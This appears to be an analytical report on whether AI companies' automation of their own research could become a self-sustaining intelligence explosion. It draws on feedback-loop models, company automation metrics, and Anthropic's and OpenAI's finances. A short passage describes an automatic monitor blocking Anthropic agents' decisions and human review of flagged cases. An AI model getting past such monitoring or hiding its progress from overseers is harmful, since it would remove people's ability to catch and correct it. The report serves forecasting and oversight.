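
For the research loop alone, the data allow a rough calibration. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three numbers:

return to research × response of capabilities to algorithms × response of research to capabilities > 1.

The *return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. According to a 2024 estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers and experimental compute at the leading laboratories have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

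They use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the response of capabilities to algorithms. Across many models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 (the mathematical constant e) is associated with a gain of roughly 6.5 points on the index. If better algorithms help as much as an equivalent increase in compute, the same figure applies to A. The condition is then 1 × 6.5 × the response of research to capabilities > 1, so that response must be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. For example, the one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

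Nobody has directly measured how much research responds to capabilities. The 9% estimate compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% a point. Clearing the 15% threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

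Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, or only 2 to 4% a point over the same 16 points. Engineers' time is also only one input to research. If labour accounts for about a third of research effort, in line with the older estimate of its share of training costs, even the fourfold gain comes to only about 3% a point.

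But 9% is an average over about a year and a half, and the latest points may have been worth more than the earlier ones. If the first eight points had raised productivity to 1.5 times its starting level and the next eight had raised it to four times that starting level, the later points would have been worth 13% each. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

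The 15% threshold is no more certain than the 9%, because it depends on how fast algorithms are improving. The estimates Cunningham and colleagues collect for frontier models range from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The table shows the threshold for four of these estimates, with research effort still tripling each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Rise in research productivity needed per index point |
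|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a response of 9% would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold, which would raise every threshold in the table. OpenAI's rapidly increasing internal use of coding agents suggests that it is. The calibration therefore gives weak evidence that the loop was below the threshold in September 2026. There is better evidence that the loop is getting stronger, because several surveys and company measures have risen over time, even where their levels are doubtful.

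A second method in the same paper gives a more sceptical estimate of the response of research to capabilities. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by the value of a more capable AI researcher relative to having more of them. Studies put that relative value at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, running AI researchers would have to take up just over half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold. No company publishes that share, and the studies predate current agents.

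### Why the threshold is hard to see

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by a different route. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where it is the average number of people each infected person infects. In his model it is the factor by which a gain in AI research ability grows or shrinks as it passes through the development of the next system:

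reproduction number = (recursive gain × share that survives) ÷ frontier hardening.

*Recursive gain* is how much a better AI researcher could raise the productivity of later research. Only part of this gain remains after testing, safety review, training and release. *Frontier hardening* is how quickly further progress gets harder. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the gain starts at 6, half of it remains, and hardening is 2, so the reproduction number is 6 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 1.5. A small gain grows from one generation of AI to the next if this number is above 1, and fades if it is below 1.

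Progress doesn't suddenly jump when the reproduction number passes 1. At a reproduction number of 1.1, with Burtsev's slow baseline pace of research and a half-year development cycle, a small gain would take about 87 years to double. With research ten times as fast, it would still take about 12 years. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold and see only what looked like ordinary progress on its charts. It could just as easily think it had crossed the threshold when it hadn't, because heavy spending can produce very fast progress while the reproduction number stays below 1.

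In the basic version of the model, more money speeds up research without changing the reproduction number. By the same logic, losing money would slow research but would not by itself push a laboratory's reproduction number back below 1. Burtsev allows for exceptions, since extra compute can also shorten the development cycle or preserve more of the gain.

The development cycle limits the speed of progress. However much research a company does, an improvement can't help build the next system until the company has trained and tested a model that contains it. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a gain grows at most 1.5-fold per cycle, so it doubles no faster than about every 10 months (6 × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5 = 10.3). A company with 18 months of funding could complete three cycles and multiply the gain by at most 1.5³, or about 3.4. Halving the cycle would halve the doubling time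 to about five months.

The reproduction number can also fall back below 1 without any loss of funding, because progress gets harder as a given approach nears its limits. In one scenario it rises slightly above 1 and drops back before AI reaches human-level ability, but AI still reaches that level in about 13 years instead of 24. These times depend on parameters that Burtsev chose for illustration, but the scenario shows that a temporary period of self-amplification can leave lasting gains, which matters if investors lose patience just as it ends.

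Laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 alone, and improvements at each add 0.3 to the other. In Burtsev's model, the pair has a combined number of 1.1, so improvements grow as they pass back and forth. If one laboratory ran out of money, the other would fall back to 0.8, so a failure at one company could slow research at a still well-funded competitor.

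### Whether software alone could be enough

The most optimistic argument about the threshold is that AI progress could keep accelerating on existing chips. Tom Davidson took an early step towards this argument in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He modelled AI progress mainly in terms of effective compute, with AI taking over a growing share of research and other work. His median estimate was that AI would need about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, with an 80% range from 10 months to 12.5 years. He put the chance of a runaway based on software alone at about 65%, and expected such a runaway to improve software 100- to 1,000-fold before it faded.

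In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson consider what would follow if AI could do every task in AI research. Companies could soon run many times more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. Each improvement in software efficiency would let the same chips run more AI researchers, which would find further improvements. Progress would accelerate if each doubling of total research effort more than doubled software efficiency.

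To check this, the paper compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. One study found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. The price of using a model of a given quality halved every 3.6 months, though part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. The paper settles on a halving time of about six months for both training and running models. Since research effort has probably grown more slowly than software has improved, it concludes that a software explosion is likely if AI fully automates the research.

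Other estimates of the return to software research fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) used computer vision data to estimate it at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Work on computer chess gave 0.83, and one estimate for language models was 1.89.

The newest calculation also gives a result very close to 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that earlier models assume enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, which implies that enough first-year students could match the best researcher at OpenAI. In his model, self-sustaining progress therefore has two requirements. AI must become able to do new kinds of research task fast enough, or the remaining human work limits the pace. It must also get more efficient at the tasks it can already do, or a fixed supply of chips is spread thinly across a growing number of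 tasks.

For new tasks, Tadepalli's return is 3.45, well above 1. He combines the growth of METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's test suite, which imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. This estimate relies heavily on the suite having a similar mix of short and long tasks to real AI research. For efficiency, he uses software improvement of about 2.5-fold a year and research staff growth of about 2.4-fold, which give a return of only 1.07. If efficiency doubled every six months, as Forethought assumed, the return would be about 1.6.

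When Tadepalli varied his inputs across the published ranges, both requirements held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. That figure mostly reflects how poorly anyone knows the rate of efficiency progress, which accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs together. He warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The result is compatible with the September calibration because it concerns where the process eventually leads, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's current strength. Progress could be below the threshold today and still cross it later, but someone would have to fund the research until then.

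Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, where the software-only argument is weakest. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls a shortage of compute for experiments one of the strongest objections to that argument. The outcome depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If AI researchers can design better tests or learn as much from small ones, extra researchers remain useful when compute is fixed. But if every good idea needs a large test, they will soon have to wait for more chips.

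Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which shows how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, plentiful researchers can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, they can do so only up to a point. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weight on both inputs, ten times as many researchers would raise research effort by a factor of 1.8, and an unlimited number would only double it.

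Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much the laboratories shifted from people to compute as compute got cheaper relative to salaries. Their simpler version gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that compute and researchers replaced each other easily. A second version, which assumed that what matters is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its best model, gave −0.10. That is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

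The data can't show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate especially, because it amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The ratio may also be far off. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The estimates would still hold if the ratio had been wrong by the same factor throughout, but nobody has shown that the factor was constant.

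Forethought's main reply to the compute objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each experiment and training run, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu's second version suggests a problem with this reply, because companies tend to use more efficient algorithms to build a more capable frontier model, and a test close to that model's size takes as large a share of their chips as before. The reply is much stronger if small experiments reliably predict results in large models, or if AI becomes better than people at making such predictions.

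If researchers can replace compute, a company whose investors stopped paying for new data centres might still reach self-sustaining acceleration with the chips it already had. If they can't, it would need new ideas to get easier to find as research went on, which is implausible. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could test this by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more compute and comparing their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

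## How much of their own research Anthropic and OpenAI say AI does

Cunningham and colleagues had to infer how much research speeds up as models improve, because only the AI companies have the data to measure it directly. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish some of that data. AI's share of their research work is clearly growing fast, but it is much harder to tell how much this speeds up the research.

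### Anthropic's index and its share of code

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D (research and development) Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided the research work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution to use without human involvement.

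Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5.

Anthropic drew the evidence from Slack messages and other internal records and had its own models rate it. If those models overrate AI's contribution, the index will be too high. The size of the jump also depends on where level 4 begins. Suppose AI did 60% of a typical task in February and 80% in August, and "most of the task" means at least 70%. That task would move from level 3 to level 4, although AI's share of it had grown by only a third.

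Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts as Claude's only the production code that the company could trace to it. It is probably an underestimate, because the tracing has gaps and other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

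The same essay contains several other measurements, all with weaknesses that Anthropic mostly acknowledges.

| Measurement | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Poll of 130 research staff, March 2026 | The median respondent reported about 4 times the output they would have without AI | People tend to overestimate this, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower |
| Coding sessions on open-ended problems | 76% succeeded without corrections in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Claude judges which sessions succeeded |
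| Speeding up code that trains a small model | About 3-fold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold | The goal is fixed, and the gain depends on how slow the original code is |
| An open problem in AI safety | AI agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results; two researchers closed 23% in about a week | People chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models |

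The agents in the safety experiment worked a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. Researchers are paid far more, so companies have a strong financial reason to give AI whatever research work it can do.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI set a target of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September, it announced in the post *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the target. The intern is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

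OpenAI chose and defined the target, then judged that it had met it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. That percentage excludes failed tasks, so if the agents had succeeded at, for example, 70% of such tasks, fewer than 35 in every 100 attempts would have succeeded without help.

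eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes a system in which people decide what needs doing and several agents work on separate pieces of it at once. It cautions that OpenAI's figures measure how much work the company hands to agents, which is different from how many researchers the agents could replace.

### Why a large share of the work can mean a small gain in speed

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could be at most five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it. Claude now produces code faster than people can review it, and staff have more new ideas than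 the company can pursue.

The 26% figure is consistent with very different overall speedups, depending mostly on how much AI speeds up the work that Claude doesn't lead. The index doesn't measure speed, so applying the same arithmetic requires assuming that the index measures shares of working time, that AI makes the work it leads ten times faster, and that it doesn't speed up another 10% of the work. The remaining 64% is at level 3, where people still direct AI closely. If AI makes this part 1.5 times faster, research as a whole goes 1.8 times faster. If AI makes it three times faster, research goes 2.9 times faster.

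Claude also does some work that would not otherwise have been done. In April 2026, it made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to make them. The fixes therefore raised AI's share of the work without saving the company four years of an employee's time.

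Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its speed. This is compatible with the fourfold gain that staff reported in March. If people's own work takes up half the length of a project and waiting for training runs takes up the rest, making the work four times faster makes the whole project only 1.6 times faster.

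Cunningham and colleagues examined a span of 16 index points. A gain of less than twofold over that span would be less than about 4.5% per point, which is about half their 9% estimate and well below the 15% threshold.

Anthropic has reasons to want both a low number, which is reassuring in a risk report, and a high one, which helps to sell shares. Fortune noted that the June essay appeared a week after the company confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, when investors valued it at $965 billion.

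METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR considered the report's staff survey weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing, and because people are bad at estimating what it asked about. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. The review covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, so it does not apply to the more capable Mythos Preview.

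### Tests of research judgement

People at both companies still choose most of the goals, so a lot depends on whether AI can learn to choose well. Anthropic tested this on records of real research sessions. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only what had happened up to then, and asked for a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher's choice or the model's was better. It preferred the choice made by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. In April 2026, it preferred Mythos Preview's choice 64% of the time.

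At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. So Claude can often spot a mistake but seldom improves on a good decision. If researchers chose well and badly equally often, Mythos Preview's suggestion would be better about 42% of the time.

An outside test gave a worse result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the papers had much the same result. The test covered only two cases, and the judges were assessing alternatives to their own work. Still, the agents fell short on the research rather than the engineering, the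 same weakness Anthropic reports.

The writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that OpenAI's results on real research tasks had been flat. OpenAI's charts show every category of research activity rising since the start of 2026. Both can be true, because a company can give its agents far more work without the agents getting much better at it.

### Time horizons and Jack Clark's forecast

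Clark expects AI to overcome these weaknesses or manage despite them. In his newsletter *Import AI 455*, he explains why he sees a better than 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. He told Axios that a person could ask such a system to make a better version of itself and it would do so "completely autonomously". He thinks a small model could train its successor within a year or two, but that this may be harder with the largest models, which are very expensive and rely on many people's work.

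He relies mainly on public evidence, including METR's time horizons, which the table gives at a 50% success rate.

| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |

Anthropic estimates that the time horizon doubles about every four months, down from every seven. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says a high degree of automation will probably require AI to complete tasks that take people several months. If the time horizon doubled every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work,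 around the end of 2027. That fits Clark's forecast, although a system that fails half the time is not yet a reliable researcher. METR may also struggle to confirm the trend, because Mythos Preview was already near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

Clark's other evidence also comes mostly from tasks with a clear goal. On CORE-Bench, where AI systems try to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, where AI systems refine small language models, the best systems scored 25 to 28% in the spring of 2026, compared with 51% for versions refined by human experts.

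Clark concedes that AI cannot yet come up with radical new ideas, but he argues that AI research seldom needs them. He says researchers mostly take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and that AI is already good at most of those steps. However, the few big ideas may account for much of the progress. Clark also sees it as a mildly discouraging sign that people still cite a ten-year-old move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as their example of machine creativity.

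### Why more data may not end the argument

Participants in the July 2025 CSET workshop disagreed about how automation would unfold. Some expected AI to take over more and more of the work, making research 10, then 100, then 1,000 times more productive. Others thought the gains would fade because each improvement would contribute too little to the next. A third view was that a few tasks would resist automation and limit the overall speedup, as in Amdahl's law. A fourth possibility was that research would keep producing new kinds of work that only people could do, so progress might be very fast but would still depend on them.

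Toner and colleagues found that new evidence might not settle the matter, because each side can explain away results that seem to favour the other. When AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic sees a basic limit to its intelligence, while an optimist sees poor software that somebody will soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, an optimist expects the rest to follow faster. A sceptic replies that companies have automated the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and will soon run out of them. Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% fits either view.

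Better measures would help somewhat. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking, among other things, the share of a company's research spending that goes on capital rather than people. This would be harder to inflate than a survey, because the company would have to move money from salaries to computing. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people, which would show how far managers trust AI's judgement.

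Participants also disagreed about whether an AI that could automate AI research would be much use elsewhere. Companies have plenty of data about their own research but much less about other industries, and AI may need a lot of data to do well in each one. If so, a company could automate its research and still depend on investors.

### What investors and voters would see

Outsiders can judge progress only by what companies release or disclose. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. According to the abstract, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems that are best at coding and research for their own use. In the detailed results, however, ten of the 20 who clearly addressed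 the question expected companies to keep such systems internal, four expected a public release, and six said it would depend or gave another qualified answer.

This was a small and self-selected group, since the team had invited 182 people. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while several academics saw major obstacles. Company staff attributed the difference to having watched progress from the inside, and said that firm believers often leave academia for such companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies have an incentive to exaggerate to their investors.

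Participants who expected secrecy most often cited competition, because a released model would also help rivals with their research. Another reason was the shortage of compute. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would lose money by renting it to customers for much less than $1 million. Ten participants mentioned financial pressure as a reason to release models. A start-up founder pointed out that the laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue.

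As long as AI companies depend on investors, they have a reason to show their best work. Researchers interviewed in 2025 for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* thought that companies' best internal models were only about one release ahead of the public ones, partly because a company's valuation depends on investors believing in its technical lead. A company that could pay for its own growth would have less reason to reveal its progress. Some interviewees also expected companies to sell a weaker version of a model and keep the strongest one.

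This makes it harder for investors to know when to stop funding a company. If they see only its weaker products, they may conclude that progress has stalled and withdraw just as its internal research is speeding up. If the company tells them about that research, they have to trust figures like Anthropic's index, which outsiders cannot easily check.

Voters would notice less of a hidden acceleration, which might delay opposition, but they might react more strongly if an accident revealed it. Such an accident could arise from the work of Anthropic's AI agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor blocked one in every 47,000 of their more than one billion decisions that month, or over 21,000 in total. A separate system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week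 to people.

The companies are also giving the public reasons to worry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his own post alongside the company's account of its research intern (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Pachocki warned that faster progress was creating new dangers, and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

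## Whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue can cover their computing commitments

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its *prospectus*, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. This gave outsiders their first full look at the finances of a frontier AI company. OpenAI has filed its prospectus only confidentially, so most figures for it still come from leaks and interviews.

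### Anthropic's revenue and losses

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.6 billion in 2025 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The table's figures come from the amended prospectus, mostly as reported in *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. The second quarter's operating profit and net loss come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Some first-quarter figures are the nine-month totals minus the second and third quarters.

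| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | | 144% | 47% |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Net loss | $14.4 billion | $66.3 billion | $23.3 billion |

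Anthropic's net losses are mostly an accounting effect. The company raised money through *convertible notes*, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rises, the shares it owes these lenders become worth more, and it must record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. These charges made up $94.3 billion of the $104 billion net loss for the nine months. Over the same period, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

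In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has used little of its investors' money. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion. This fits poorly with Cunningham and colleagues' view that investors finance more of AI companies' budgets than revenue does. But Anthropic rents most of its compute, and some of its suppliers borrow to build the data centres, so investors may be paying for much of Anthropic's expansion through those suppliers.

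Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the second. The company estimated that price cuts had cost it about $600 million. Mowshowitz thinks customers also liked its models less than OpenAI's, and expects Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, to win some of them back. Demand still exceeded the computing capacity Anthropic had booked, so it bought $5 billion worth of short-term compute at much higher prices. That purchase and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations were the main reasons for the quarter's operating loss. Without the donation charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

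Anthropic spends most of its compute budget on research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that $2.4 billion of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of the year went on serving customers, and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude. After paying the cost of serving customers, Anthropic had 85 cents left from each dollar of revenue, or 66 cents after marketing and partner fees. If investors stopped funding Anthropic, it could probably survive as a profitable business by cutting research, but that would slow or end its progress towards the decisive threshold.

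### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, in its amendment of 2 November, which also gives a rough schedule. The total rose to $900.9 billion by 10 November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion |
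| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $448 billion | about $30 billion |

So the heaviest payments fall between late 2027 and 2030, when forecasters expect either a takeoff or a slowdown. The actual bills will probably be higher. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* notes that the total excludes the $125–150 billion Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips and more than $20 billion for AMD chips, because neither deal has a fixed price.

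Anthropic can't easily get out of most of these contracts. Tom's Hardware found the terms below in the first filing. Google's amount has been updated from the amendment.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161 billion | five years from delivery | only after a default |
| Google | at least $121 billion | 2033 | only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
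| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | 2036 | only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $45 billion | 2033 | after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | up to $45 billion | 2033 | in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | about $41 billion | 2034 | most of it, if Lambda cannot secure a building in time |

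The SpaceX contracts are the main exception. Their fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave on 90 days' notice (Infobae, *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo*, 2026). At full delivery they cost about $3.1 billion a month, so leaving would save Anthropic up to $37 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors (*Anthropic, Amended*, 2026) expects Anthropic to drop these contracts first, because they cost more per month than any other. But SpaceX can leave too, and it owns a rival AI developer, xAI.

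About $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions that might not be met, such as a supplier finding finance, or on contracts that one side can end. Only $4.3 billion of this falls in the first year. If lenders cut back on AI, some of these suppliers may never build the data centres. Anthropic would then owe less, which would make its finances look better, but its research would suffer from having less compute.

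In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Herrera and Kahn (2026) report that Anthropic has fixed bills, but about 80% of its revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use and can often stop with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future revenue, about a fifth of what Anthropic owes its suppliers over the following year. The company has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

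### The share listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its announced range of $70 to $78. They began trading on 19 November. The sale raised $93.5 billion, the most ever for a listing. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold some of their own shares (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the same price.

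Several of those buyers also supply Anthropic's compute or the chips it runs on, so some of their money will come back to them as payments. The $26 billion would cover more than a third of Anthropic's first-year commitments, but it is weaker evidence of confidence in the company than the same amount from investors with nothing to sell to it.

| Date | Share price |
|---|---|
| 18 November | $83, the offer price |
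| 19 November | opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 |
| 24 November | fell below $83 for the first time |
| 25 November | low of $73.85 |
| 30 November | closed at $106.45 |
| 3 December | record of $122.18 |

Anthropic's shares fell along with the wider market. Investors were worried about returns on AI spending and political obstacles to data centres. A portfolio manager quoted in The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* thought they were sceptical of the market rather than of Anthropic. By 3 December the company was worth about $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Part of the recovery may have come from index funds that had to buy the shares when Anthropic joined an index on 30 November. The next test is 15 December, when existing shareholders can start selling up to 303 million shares, according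 to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site.

A fall in the share price doesn't take money from a company that has just sold its shares. If someone who paid $83 sells at $74, the seller bears the loss and Anthropic keeps its $83. Unhappy shareholders also can't take control of the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of some directors, and a separate trust elects the majority of the board.

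Anthropic's share price will affect how easily it can raise more money. To raise another $100 billion, it would have to sell about 820 million shares at $122 each or 1.35 billion at $74, and the larger sale would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. If the price fell, employees who hold shares or options would also lose money and might ask for more of their pay in cash, and lenders would probably become more cautious. Anthropic's bonds already have a BB+ rating, one step below *investment grade*, the level that many cautious lenders require. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the listing that he hoped to reach that level and borrow more.

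### How long Anthropic's money would last

The listing left Anthropic with enough cash to keep going for several years, although the answer depends on whether it only pays its existing bills or keeps expanding. The calculation below rests on these assumptions:

1. Anthropic starts with $249 billion. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the two share sales added $117.6 billion before underwriters' fees of about $0.6 billion.
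2. Revenue starts at the third-quarter pace of $67.8 billion a year.
3. Costs other than compute take 27% of revenue. In the third quarter Anthropic reported an operating margin of 15% before donations and share-based pay, so its other costs came to 85% of revenue. Compute accounted for 58 percentage points of that.
4. The compute bill for the year from October 2026 is $69.8 billion, the amount already committed.
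5. Anthropic pays no tax, earns no interest and raises no new money.

In the first case, revenue never grows and Anthropic buys only what it has already promised to buy. It would have 73% of $67.8 billion, or $49.5 billion a year, to spend on compute. By the end of 2030 it would have paid out $447.5 billion and had $210 billion of revenue available to cover it, a shortfall of about $56 billion a year. The $249 billion would cover that shortfall for about 4.5 years, until just past the end of 2030, when the average bill drops below what revenue would cover. Anthropic could therefore barely meet its commitments without any growth, but not if it also paid for the extra Google and AMD chips.

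But a company racing to automate research is unlikely to stop buying compute. The first year's bill of $69.8 billion is 77% higher than the third-quarter pace of $39.5 billion. If the bill kept growing at 77% a year and revenue stayed flat, Anthropic would spend $20 billion more than it earned in the first year and $74 billion more in the second. That would leave $155 billion for a third year that needed $169 billion, so the money would run out after 2.9 years, in late summer 2029.

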